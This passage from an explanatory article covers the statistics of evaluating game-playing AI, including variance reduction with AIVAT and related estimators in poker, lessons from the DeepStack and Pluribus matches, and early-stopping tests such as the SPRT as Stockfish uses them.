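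The dispute was about what NooK had won. Noam Brown, who had built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm and was by then at Meta, objected in comments that Fortune (2022) reported. Every deal started from a predetermined contract, so NooK skipped the bidding, which Brown called the hardest part of bridge. It also faced fixed robots, which were the best available but weaker than human experts, and he argued that playing with adaptable humans is much harder. The result is strong evidence that NooK was better than these champions at playing out a given contract against those robots, but more deals of the same kind would not have shown that it could beat the champions at bridge.

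### Duplicate deals for language models

Variance is a problem again in poker tests of language models, which are easy to set up and easy to stop too soon. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Game Arena* that, as far as they know, no earlier poker test of language models had used duplicate deals. They give a figure of about 3,800 hands per model for PokerBattle, an online event held in 2025. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95% interval after that many hands would be the measured edge plus or minus about 410 mbb/hand, which is wide enough to hide almost any difference between good models.

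Game Arena had ten models available in February 2026 play one another. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice with the seats exchanged, for 900,000 hands in total and 180,000 per model. GPT-5.2 won the most, at about 470 mbb/hand, with a 95% interval of 400 to 540. OpenAI's o3 followed at about 300 (220 to 380) and Grok 4 at about 270 (150 to 390). Even with this many hands, o3 and Grok 4 are too close to rank.

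The intervals are wider than one might expect from mirrored deals. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds and no mirroring at all, 180,000 hands would give a margin of about 60 mbb/hand, while GPT-5.2's is about 70. The likely reason is that the models play wildly, which makes the pots bigger and the results more variable. GPT-5.2 voluntarily put chips in the pot on 96% of its hands. Each model also saw the full history of the previous hands in a 100-hand episode, including the opponent's private cards, so that it could adapt. As the histories of the two mirrored episodes diverged, so did the models' decisions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allowed for this by treating each episode as one unit when they calculated the intervals.

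In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. In a second version, every game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed much the same, which suggests that the first result did not depend on the models' habit of choosing the Sicilian Defense.

Tests without such controls often end with several models tied. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments, and the four in the middle finished within 2,000 chips of each other, with overlapping intervals. Playing enough hands to separate the models can be expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that 150,000 hands with a leading language model would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each version tested. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead has each model play against one strong program and corrects the results with AIVAT. It reports that this gives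 the same statistical significance with a tenth of the hands.

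## Subtracting luck from a result

Duplicate play reduces luck by giving both sides the same deal. Testers can also play the game normally and correct the score afterwards. They estimate how much each card helped or hurt the player and subtract that amount from the result to get a luck-adjusted estimate. This method doesn't require a second room or a teammate, and it can handle cards that arrive after the first bets. Its most advanced form also corrects for the program's own random choices.

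### Control variates

The general method, known to statisticians as control variates, is older than computer poker. Suppose a tester wants to know the average of a noisy quantity v, such as the chips a player wins per hand. The tester can also measure a second quantity, w, and knows its true average, ω, exactly. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the adjusted result as

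v − c(w − ω)

where c is a number the tester chooses. Since w − ω averages zero, subtracting any multiple of it leaves the average of v unchanged. If w tends to be high when v is high, the subtraction also removes some of the noise. With the best choice of c, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between v and w, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

In a card game, w can be an estimate of how much the player will win from the position just after a card arrives. A rule that assigns such an estimate to every position is a value function. The tester knows the odds of each card, and can therefore work out the average estimate over all the cards that might have come. The correction for the card is

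average value before the card − value after the card

and the tester adds it to the final result.

Suppose a player gets either a good card or a bad card, with equal chances, and wins by 4 with the good card but loses by 2 with the bad one. The value function is +3 after the good card and −3 after the bad one, so the average value before the card is 0. With the good card, the correction is 0 − 3 = −3, and the adjusted result is 4 − 3 = 1. With the bad card, the correction is 0 − (−3) = 3, and the adjusted result is −2 + 3 = 1. The player's expected payoff is the average of 4 and −2, which is also 1, so the tester learns it from a single game, whichever card comes.

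The correction is perfect here because the two values match the game exactly. The next table shows the same game with other values.

| Value after good / bad card | Adjusted result, good card | Adjusted result, bad card | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| +3 / −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 / −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −3 / +3 | 7 | −5 | 1 | 6 |

The average is 1 in every row. A poor value function makes the adjusted results noisier, and one that rates good situations as bad and bad ones as good makes them noisier than the uncorrected results, but neither changes the average. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

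The proof is short. Let a chance event have several possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be any numbers at all. The average value before the event is A = Σ pᵢVᵢ. If outcome j happens, the correction is A − Vⱼ. Its average over all the outcomes is

Σ pⱼ(A − Vⱼ) = A − Σ pⱼVⱼ = A − A = 0

A real game has many chance events, and the players' decisions affect which of them occur. But the correction for each event averages zero regardless of what happened before it, so the sum of all the corrections also averages zero.

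Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues proved this for any game or task in which some of the probabilities are known (*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, 2006). They also showed that every unbiased estimator has this form for some value function. The variance is lowest when the value function gives the true expected payoff from each position, and close to that minimum when the function is nearly right.

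The proof depends on the tester having the right probabilities. If the tester assumes probabilities pᵢ and the real ones are qᵢ, the average correction is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)Vᵢ, which is usually not zero. The odds of a shuffled deck are known, so testers can correct for the cards. They can't correct for a human's choices, because they don't know the odds. When a professional bluffs with a weak hand, the tester sees the bluff but doesn't know that he would have bluffed 30% of the time. A program can record its odds, so testers can correct for its choices as they do for cards.

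### DIVAT and MIVAT

Zinkevich and colleagues illustrate the difference between luck and skill with a hand of fixed-bet Texas hold'em. Alice has a pair of jacks and Bob has a six and a five. Alice raises and Bob calls. Alice goes on to lose nine small bets because the first three shared cards include two more sixes, which give Bob three of a kind. Zinkevich and colleagues still judge that Alice outplayed him. She started with much better cards, and at the end she checked instead of betting, which saved her a big bet.

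Putting numbers on such a judgment requires a value function. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, built one called DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool. It values a position in hindsight, using both players' cards, by working out what would happen if both bet according to a fixed policy that an expert wrote. For example, if one player's hand is in the 70th percentile of strength and the other's is in the 90th, then under the policy the first player bets, the second raises and the first calls, so each puts in two bets. Real players bluff and set traps, so these values are approximate, but the proof above guarantees that the adjusted result is still right on average. Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on 70,000 hands that a program played against itself. It cut the standard deviation from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1, so a match needs less than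 a fifth as many hands for the same precision.

DIVAT works only for two-player poker with fixed bets, the game its policy covers. In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, White and Bowling replaced the expert with machine learning. Their method, MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), starts from simple features of a position, such as the size of the pot and the chance that a hand will beat a random one. It then finds the combination of features that gives the lowest variance on a large set of past hands.

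In two-player fixed-bet poker, MIVAT did nearly as well as DIVAT without using an expert policy. On hands between a program and human players, the standard deviation was 5.67 for the money won, 2.24 with DIVAT and 2.39 with MIVAT. MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by about a quarter in two-player no-limit poker, for which nobody had yet built a useful value function, and by about a fifth in six-player fixed-bet poker. White and Bowling suggest that better features would help in both games. Reducing the standard deviation by a quarter cuts the number of hands needed by roughly 40%, which is useful but not enough to shorten a match from several weeks to a few days.

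### The cards the program might have held

DIVAT and MIVAT need only the cards. A tester who also has the program's strategy, meaning the probability of every action with every possible hand, can remove more luck. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) did this by scoring other hands the program could have held, a method that later papers call imaginary observations.

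Suppose the program bets 10 chips on the last round and its opponent calls. The program was equally likely to have started with a strong hand, which would win the 10 chips, or a weak one, which would lose them. It always bets the strong hand but bets the weak one only a third of the time, so after a bet it has the strong hand with probability 3/4. The average result is 3/4 × 10 − 1/4 × 10 = 5 chips, and the tester records 5 whichever hand the program had.

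The tester doesn't need to know how often the opponent calls such bets. The opponent can't see the program's cards, so the probability of a call is the same whether the program's hand is strong or weak. That probability multiplies both cases and cancels when the tester averages them. The program's own betting probabilities don't cancel, because they depend on its cards.

Bowling and colleagues applied the same reasoning to moments when the program could have ended the hand by folding. In a million hands between two programs, averaging over the private cards reduced the standard deviation from 5,103 to 4,213 thousandths of a small bet. Using the possible folds alone didn't reduce it, but combining both methods with a simpler version of DIVAT brought it down to 1,778, compared with 1,935 for DIVAT alone.

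In a normal game, a player who folds does not show their cards, so the record of the match is incomplete. When Bowling and colleagues applied DIVAT to the hands where they could see all the cards and used the plain winnings for the others, the result for one program was off by about 81 thousandths of a small bet per hand, more than the 50 or so that strong players aim to win. Organizers who want to adjust for luck therefore need a dealer or a server that saves every card, including folded ones.

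### AIVAT

None of these methods corrects for the random choices that a good poker player has to make during a hand. Suppose the program bluffs a quarter of the time with a weak hand, and this time its opponent is weak too. The value function puts the program at +5 if it bluffs and −3 if it checks, so the average value before the choice is 1/4 × 5 − 3/4 × 3 = −1. If the program bluffs, it has been lucky, and the correction is −1 − 5 = −6. If it checks, the correction is −1 + 3 = +2. The corrections average zero because the program checks three times as often as it bluffs.

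AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, adds this correction to the earlier ones. Burch and colleagues define the adjusted result of a hand z as

AIVAT(z) = Σ π(z′)v(z′) / Σ π(z′) + Σ k(H)

The first part is the average over imaginary observations. Each z′ is a version of the hand that differs only in the program's private cards, and v(z′) is the program's payoff in that version. The weight π(z′) is the probability of the deal and the program's actions in that version, leaving out the probability of the opponent's actions.

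The second part adds up the corrections, one for each moment H at which the dealer or the program acted:

k(H) = Σ π(h·a)u(h·a) / Σ π(h) − Σ π(h·a\*)u(h·a\*) / Σ π(h·a\*)

Here h runs over the positions the program could have been in at that moment, one for each hand it might have held. The letter a stands for any event that could have happened next, a\* is the event that did happen, and u is the value function. As in the game with two cards, the first fraction is the average value before the event and the second is the value after it, but both are now averaged over all the hands the program might have held.

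Burch and colleagues work through a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card is dealt after the first round of betting. In their example, the program gets a queen and its opponent a king. Both check, and the shared card is a jack. The program checks again, the opponent bets 4 chips, and the program calls and loses 5 in all. MIVAT starts from −5 and corrects for the three cards. AIVAT replaces the −5 with an average over the cards the program might have held, then makes five corrections, for the king, the jack, the program's two checks and its call. It doesn't correct for the opponent's check and bet, because the tester doesn't know how likely they were.

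Leduc hold'em is small enough to test the method under ideal conditions. When a program played itself and the value function came from that same strategy, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006, even with knowledge of only one side's strategy. Against an opponent that called and raised at random, the same value function was much less accurate, and the standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4.

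The more important test was the million hands of no-limit hold'em from the last section. The standard deviation of 25.96 chips in the table is the same 13 big blinds per hand given there.

| Estimator | What the tester needs besides the cards | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Hands for the 95% interval to exclude zero with an edge of 100 mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | nothing | 25.96 | about 65,000 |
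| MIVAT | a value function | 21.29 | about 44,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | a value function and the program's strategy | 16.07 | about 25,000 |
| AIVAT | a value function and the program's strategy | 8.10 | about 6,300 |

AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the chip count, even with a crude value function taken from a simplified game that lumps most card situations together. It uses the same information as the method in the row above it but needs only a quarter as many hands, which shows that much of the noise came from the program's own choices.

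### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The first big test with people used DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks in late 2016 (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). Only 11 finished, but together the 33 players completed 44,852 hands.

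DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand in chips, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 220. AIVAT estimated its edge at 486, plus or minus 40. The two estimates are close because luck had almost evened out over the event. Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

The AI's chip count alone was more than four standard errors above zero, so its win was statistically significant even without AIVAT. Burch and colleagues nevertheless write that AIVAT enabled the first statistically significant AI victory over professionals at this game. AIVAT made the biggest difference to the individual matches, where luck had not evened out.

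| Opponent | DeepStack's result in chips (mbb/hand) | DeepStack's luck-adjusted result (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| All 33 players | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

Lesnoy finished ahead of DeepStack in chips, but after the adjustment he was losing heavily, so he had been lucky with his cards. Laak played much better than his chip count suggests. Sturc did best by either measure. His adjusted result slightly favors DeepStack, but the interval runs from −49 to 189, so he may have been as good as the program or better.

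Of the 11 players who finished, only four had lost by a statistically significant margin in chips, but ten had after the AIVAT adjustment. Moravčík and colleagues gave prizes to the three finishers with the best adjusted scores, so Lesnoy, who would have come second in chips, came eighth and did not get a prize.

Burch and colleagues contrast this with the 20-day Libratus match, which gave a significant result only for the players as a group. The comparison slightly favors AIVAT, since DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large as Libratus's. But 3,000 hands is only a few days of play, and without the adjustment, the typical 95% interval for one player was about ±700 mbb/hand.

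The proof shows that the corrections average zero for any value function, so using DeepStack's own doesn't bias the result. If the program overrates certain positions, its errors widen the interval but don't shift it. It does matter that DeepStack's researchers trained the value function before the match.

Players also could not improve their scores by adapting their play to the method. This matters when money depends on the adjusted score, and Burch and colleagues give it as a reason to insist on an unbiased estimator.

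### Matches to the last chip

In the main event, both players' chips were reset to the starting amount after every hand. DeepStack also played 28 freezeout matches, in which play continues until one player has all the chips. It won 14 and lost 14, a win rate of 0.5 ± 0.2. AIVAT's estimate of the win rate was 0.59 ± 0.018.

A program with an even record can still be clearly better than its opponents, because luck affects the record. Suppose that in one match the players have equal chips and bet them all, and that DeepStack has an 80% chance of winning before the last cards come. If it loses, the raw result is 0, but the last cards lowered its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0, so the correction adds 0.8 and the match counts as 0.8. If it wins, the correction subtracts 0.2 and the match again counts as 0.8. The adjusted score therefore depends mainly on how often DeepStack got into good positions,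 and hardly at all on the luck of the last cards.

Burch and colleagues used DeepStack's share of all the chips on the table as the value function. This share closely approximates the chance of winning a two-player match. Without the adjustment, the 28-match record would need to be about a hundred times as long to reach the same precision.

### Ten, thirty or forty-four times fewer hands

Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation in the DeepStack event by 85%, and that the match therefore needed 44 times fewer hands. An 85% cut does give about 44, since 1/0.15² ≈ 44. But in their published intervals, the half-width fell from 220 to 40, a cut of 82%, which gives only (220/40)² ≈ 30 times fewer hands. Rounding cannot account for the difference. The same calculation for each of the 11 players who finished gives between 21 and 47 times fewer hands, so 44 is near the top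 of the range.

Even with a 30-fold saving, the event was as informative as about 1.3 million hands scored by plain chip counting. The saving is three times as large as in the self-play test because DeepStack's value function was far more accurate than the crude one used there. The figure therefore doesn't carry over to other matches or value functions.

AIVAT is now a common way to keep down the cost of testing language models. In the benchmark of Provost and colleagues, each model plays 5,000 hands. A language model can't list its probabilities for every hand it might have held, but AIVAT needs only one side's strategy, and the tester knows the strategy of the opponent, GTO Wizard AI. *PokerSkill*, which uses the same service, reports that AIVAT reduces variance about 30 times, so that 5,000 hands give about as much precision as 150,000 would without it. Provost and colleagues report only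 a tenfold reduction. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, the 95% interval after 5,000 hands would be about plus or minus 65 mbb/hand with a 30-fold reduction and 115 with a tenfold one. The interval for the match in question is therefore a better guide than a general multiplier. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines the same estimator with rules for stopping a match early.

### Pluribus, which lost chips and won

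In poker with more than two players, the program accounts for a smaller share of the luck, and the tester can correct for less of it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) tested Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, in two ways. In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars at poker.

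Pluribus finished that experiment behind in chips. Kim and Sandholm calculate its unadjusted result as −70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT, it was ahead by 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. The change of sign isn't suspicious in itself, because with the larger standard error, a program whose true edge was 48 mbb/hand would finish at −70 or worse about 9% of the time.

The adjusted result is less decisive than the word "superhuman" in the title suggests. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable and got a p-value of 0.028, so a program with no edge would do at least this well 2.8% of the time. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, which doesn't meet the 5% standard, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand.

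In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, both winners of major titles, played 5,000 hands each. Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes how they added a form of duplicate play to AIVAT for this experiment. They replayed each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. The copy is as good as its opponents, so its expected payoff is zero, and the subtraction removes luck without changing the human's expected result. The humans lost by 33 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. This supports the first result, though the second experiment tested something different, how one human does against five copies of Pluribus.

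AIVAT can't correct the human players' results as fully. Brown and Sandholm point out that most of a person's hands at a six-player table barely involve Pluribus, which leaves little except the cards to correct for. Even with this smaller correction, the player who played the most hands, 9,121, had a standard error of 86 mbb/hand, more than three times that of Pluribus. The experiment could therefore show whether Pluribus was winning, but not which of the 13 professionals was best.

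Other researchers can't fully check the main result because Pluribus's probabilities aren't public, though the hands are. Brown and Sandholm kept the code private because people play poker for money. Without the probabilities, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT. When Kim and Sandholm applied MIVAT with a value function of White and Bowling's type, they got −98 mbb/hand with a standard error of 85, which is compatible with an edge of 48 but doesn't confirm it. Others can verify a luck-adjusted win only if the developer publishes the program's probabilities along with the hands.

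### Tuning the value function after the match

The proof that corrections average zero holds for any value function, as long as the tester chooses the function without looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm showed that the method can fail badly if the tester looks first.

The game with two cards shows why. The player got the good card and won by 4. A tester who already knows this can set the value of the good card to −96 and the value of the bad card to +96. The average before the card is still 0, so the correction is +96 and the adjusted result is a win by 100. With +104 for the good card and −104 for the bad card, the adjusted result would be a loss by 100. Either pair would have been unbiased if the tester had fixed it before the deal, when the bad card was still possible and would have produced an equally large error in the opposite direction.

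In a long match, the good and bad cards both come up many times, so a tester with only two values to choose could not cheat by much. Real poker has so many positions that most hands reach some that no other hand in the match reaches. Kim and Sandholm gave their value function a separate adjustable number for each position that came up, or could have come up, in the 10,000 Pluribus hands, then used an optimization procedure to adjust the numbers.

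First they tuned the procedure for the lowest possible variance. In the resulting estimates, Pluribus and all 13 professionals were winning by more than 2,000 mbb/hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. This is impossible, since every chip that one player wins comes from another. Next they tuned it to make each player's result as significant as possible, first as a win and then as a loss. After ten rounds of adjustment, the estimates had every player winning in the first case and losing in the second. Each estimate was at least 19 standard errors from zero, and those for Pluribus were more than 90 in both directions.

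They stress that Brown and Sandholm's own results were correct, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule. White and Bowling avoided the problem by training MIVAT on 450,000 hands and testing it on 50,000 others. Milder versions of the mistake would be much harder to spot than 14 winners at one table. With all hands weighted equally, three reasonable ways of learning a value function gave Pluribus −98, −80 and −25 mbb/hand on the Pluribus data. A tester who tried all three and reported only the result they liked best would have a biased result, even though each method was sound. Testers can prevent this by publishing the value function before the first hand, or at least by giving a copy to someone independent.

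### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving more weight to hands whose adjusted results are less uncertain. A value function learned from examples is more reliable in common positions than in rare ones, and some learning methods report the uncertainty of each value. The tester can use these uncertainties to work out the variance of each hand's adjusted result, then take an average that weights each hand in proportion to one divided by its variance. Among all weighted averages of independent results, this one has the lowest variance.

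On the Pluribus data, the weighting reduced the standard error of one version of MIVAT from 99 to 75 mbb/hand, so a match would need 43% fewer hands. But this version learned from only 1,000 hands at a time and was noisier than the raw chip count, which had a standard error of 88. Compared with the chip count, the weighted estimate needs about 27% fewer hands, and its standard error is still three times that of AIVAT.

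The weighting can also introduce bias, because a hand's weight may be related to its result. If a program earns most of its money in big, unusual pots, whose value is also the hardest to estimate, the weighted average will be too low. Kim and Sandholm argue that the learning methods they used should avoid this problem in theory, and they estimated the bias at only 3 mbb/hand for the version above. With two simpler methods they tried, however, the weighting moved Pluribus's result from −80 to 0, with an estimated bias of 80, while the standard error fell only from 83 to 74. A tester who has the program's probabilities can do much better with AIVAT and equal weights, without risking this bias.

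## When a match may be stopped early

Testers can stop a match early to save money and the players' time, for example if the program is far ahead after a third of the hands. But they need methods designed for early stopping, because the intervals and sample sizes in the earlier sections assume a match length fixed in advance.

### Stopping at the first favorable look

Suppose two players are exactly equal, and a tester checks after every game whether the 95% confidence interval excludes an even score. Each check is another chance for a false positive. Many of these false positives would disappear by the end of a fixed-length match, but a tester who stops at the first one won't see that happen.

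Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, calculates the error for a company that compares two versions of a web page. If the true rate is 50% and the company checks after every observation, giving up after 150, it has a 26.1% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, instead of 5%. The same numbers apply to a match of up to 150 games between equal players.

Two evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. The medical statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten checks raise it to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A tester who kept playing and checking forever would be certain to get a false positive eventually. McPherson also calculated that a tester who plans ten checks in advance can keep the overall rate at 5% by calling a result significant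 only at the 1.07% level.

Stopping at a high point also exaggerates the winner's edge, even when the edge is real. If the halfway report from the Claudico match is right, stopping then would have put the humans' edge at 157 mbb/hand instead of the final 92.

### Announcing only the matches that went well

A developer can make the same error without stopping any match early. Suppose a program is exactly as good as each of ten champions and plays five games against each. It has a 1 in 32 chance of sweeping any one match, but a 27% chance of sweeping at least one of the ten. If the developer announces only the sweep, readers will think the chance of such a result was 1 in 32 instead of 27%.

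*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the top scorer also tends to be a better model, but its published score will still be too high on average.

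Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test at once. The equivalent for games is to announce each match before it starts. The methods in the rest of this section let a tester stop a single match early, but they don't correct for unreported matches.

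### The sequential probability ratio test

The standard method for stopping early is the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The US Navy wanted to find the better of two projectile designs without firing more rounds than necessary, and this problem led to the test. The SPRT compares two hypotheses that the tester chooses in advance.

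Suppose the hypotheses are that a program wins 50% of its games and that it wins 55%. The tester keeps a running number, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far if the true rate is 55% divided by its probability if the true rate is 50%. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, there are two boundaries:

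- At 0.95/0.05 = 19, the tester stops and concludes that the rate is 55%.
- At 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, the tester stops and concludes that the rate is 50%.

The match continues until the program reaches one of the boundaries. A program that won every game would reach the upper boundary after 31 games, and one that lost every game would reach the lower boundary after 28.

The tester can check after every game because the boundaries already allow for it. If the true rate is 50%, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the next ratio is on average (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1 times the current one. The average ratio therefore stays at 1 throughout, including at the moment the match stops. Let q be the chance that the match ends at 19 rather than 1/19. Then

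19q + (1 − q)/19 = 1

which gives q = 0.05. This ignores the small amount by which the last game can carry the ratio past a boundary.

The average length of the match comes from the logarithm of the ratio. The boundaries are then at 2.94 and −2.94, since ln 19 ≈ 2.94. If the program really wins 55% of its games, the logarithm rises by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per game. The match ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the final logarithm averages 0.9 × 2.94 ≈ 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0050 gives about 530 games. A test of fixed length with the same two error rates needs about 1,080.

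| True win rate | Chance of concluding 55% | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | about 530 |
| 52.5% | 50% | about 860 |
| 55% | 95% | about 530 |
| 60% | nearly 100% | about 200 |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The test's advantage is smaller when the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. In the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, tests of 1% against 2% take an average of about 639 observations if the true rate is 1%, 607 if it is 2%, and 925 at a point between them. A single match can also run far longer than the average. In the example, more than a quarter of matches would last beyond 1,080 games if the true rate were 52.5%. Testers therefore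 need to plan for long matches as well as average ones.

An SPRT selects one of two hypotheses and does not estimate the program's win rate. If a program truly wins 52.5% of its games, the test is equally likely to stop at either boundary, and both conclusions would be wrong.

How quickly a strong player can finish also depends on the choice of hypotheses. Ataraxos won 15 of its 16 decisive games against Niemeijer. A test of 50% against 55% would not have reached a decision by the end, because the likelihood ratio would have been only 3.8. In a test of 50% against 75%, each win multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, so the series would have ended by the 14th game at the latest, whatever the order of the results. But stopping then would have given Niemeijer less time to find a weakness, and the SPRT assumes that the chance of winning never changes. The test saves games when the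 question is who is better now, but it can hide whether a human can learn to beat the program.

### How Stockfish tests its changes

That assumption is reasonable for matches between two chess programs, which don't tire or learn from game to game. Stockfish, an open-source program among the strongest in the world, uses the SPRT to decide which code changes to accept. Its testing system, Fishtest, runs the games on volunteers' computers, according to Stockfish's *Get Involved*.

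A new version of Stockfish plays the current one, first in short games where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it plays longer games with six times as much time. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes this procedure and gives examples in which the test stops when the logarithm of the ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94, the same boundaries as above.

Chess engine tests look for differences much smaller than 5 percentage points. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish's developers use short games to test a gain of 0 Elo points against a gain of 2, while most weaker engines are tested with 0 against 10, which takes far fewer games. On the ordinary Elo scale, a gain of 2 points means scoring about 50.3%. Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system, adjusts the scale for how variable the results are, so that the expected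 length of a test doesn't depend on how often the programs draw.

One change from February 2026, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), passed its short test after 89,472 games with a score of 50.22% (23,291 wins, 22,895 losses and 43,286 draws). It then passed the longer test after 95,880 games.

These numbers would be even higher without duplicate play. Fishtest scores the two games from each opening as a unit with five possible results, from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* says that this saves a substantial amount of testing. In the published results for the February change, the variance of the pair scores is about 51% of what it would be if the two games were unrelated, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.49. This cuts the number of games needed almost in half.

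Developers use different hypotheses when they simplify the code, because simpler code is useful even if the program plays no better. These tests compare the hypothesis that a change loses 1.75 points with the hypothesis that it gains 0.25. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records a simplification that passed after 517,472 short games with a score of 49.97%, although it lost 304 more games than it won. A change in August 2026 failed after 376,800 games with a score of 49.91%, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). Telling these two results apart takes more games than any human champion could play.

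A change that makes no difference has about a 5% chance of passing the short test and a smaller chance of passing the long one, so fewer than 1 in 400 pass both. A test that stops at a boundary tends to overstate the gain, so Stockfish's developers measure the program's progress in separate matches.

### Intervals that allow constant checking

Testers often want to know how large an edge is, and may not have two particular values in mind. A confidence sequence estimates the edge with a series of intervals, one after each game, and there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. With ordinary intervals, the 95% applies only to a single match length chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that a tester using a confidence sequence can stop for any reason, or continue after having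 planned to stop, without losing the guarantee.

A simple version for wins and losses builds on the likelihood ratio. For every possible win rate p, the tester compares the probability of the record under p with its average probability over all win rates from 0 to 1. If the true rate is p, the second probability has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming 20 times the first, however long the match lasts. The tester discards each p for which this happens and keeps the rest. After w wins in n games, the remaining values are those for which

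C(n, w) · p^w · (1 − p)^(n − w) > 0.05/(n + 1)

The left side is the binomial probability of the record from the section on wins and losses.

| Record | Exact 95% interval, length fixed in advance | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 48% to 100% | 38% to 100% |
| 15–1 (Ataraxos against Niemeijer, draws left out) | 70% to nearly 100% | 60% to nearly 100% |
| 60–40 | 50% to 70% | 44% to 75% |
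| 189–67 (Generals.io agent against one top human) | 68% to 79% | 64% to 82% |

Intervals that allow a match to be stopped at any time have to be wider than ordinary ones. Howard and colleagues report that a good confidence sequence can stay within twice the width of an ordinary interval over a huge range of sample sizes. Ataraxos's lead over Niemeijer is large enough that the result would be convincing with these wider intervals, even if the organizers had been free to stop whenever they liked.

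Poker is harder because a hand can be worth anything from a fraction of a blind to a player's whole stack. The exact methods need a known limit on the result of a single hand or some similar assumption. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) presents an asymptotic version that uses the standard deviation measured so far and needs no such limit. Its guarantee is approximate and becomes reliable only as the number of hands grows. With the settings used in the poker study below, its confidence interval is about 55% wider than an ordinary one after 1,000 hands and more than twice as wide after 100.

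### AV-AIVAT

Boning Li, Yu Chen and Longbo Huang of Tsinghua University combined these intervals with AIVAT in August 2026. AIVAT, the luck-adjusted estimator from the last section, needs a value function that the tester chose without seeing the results. The method in *AV-AIVAT* allows the value function to improve during the match, as long as no hand influences its own correction. Each hand goes through the same steps:

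1. Before the hand, the tester fixes the value function, using only earlier hands.
2. Before each card or action by the program, the tester records the probabilities of what could happen and decides whether to correct for it.
3. After the hand, the tester computes the luck-adjusted result and updates the confidence sequence.
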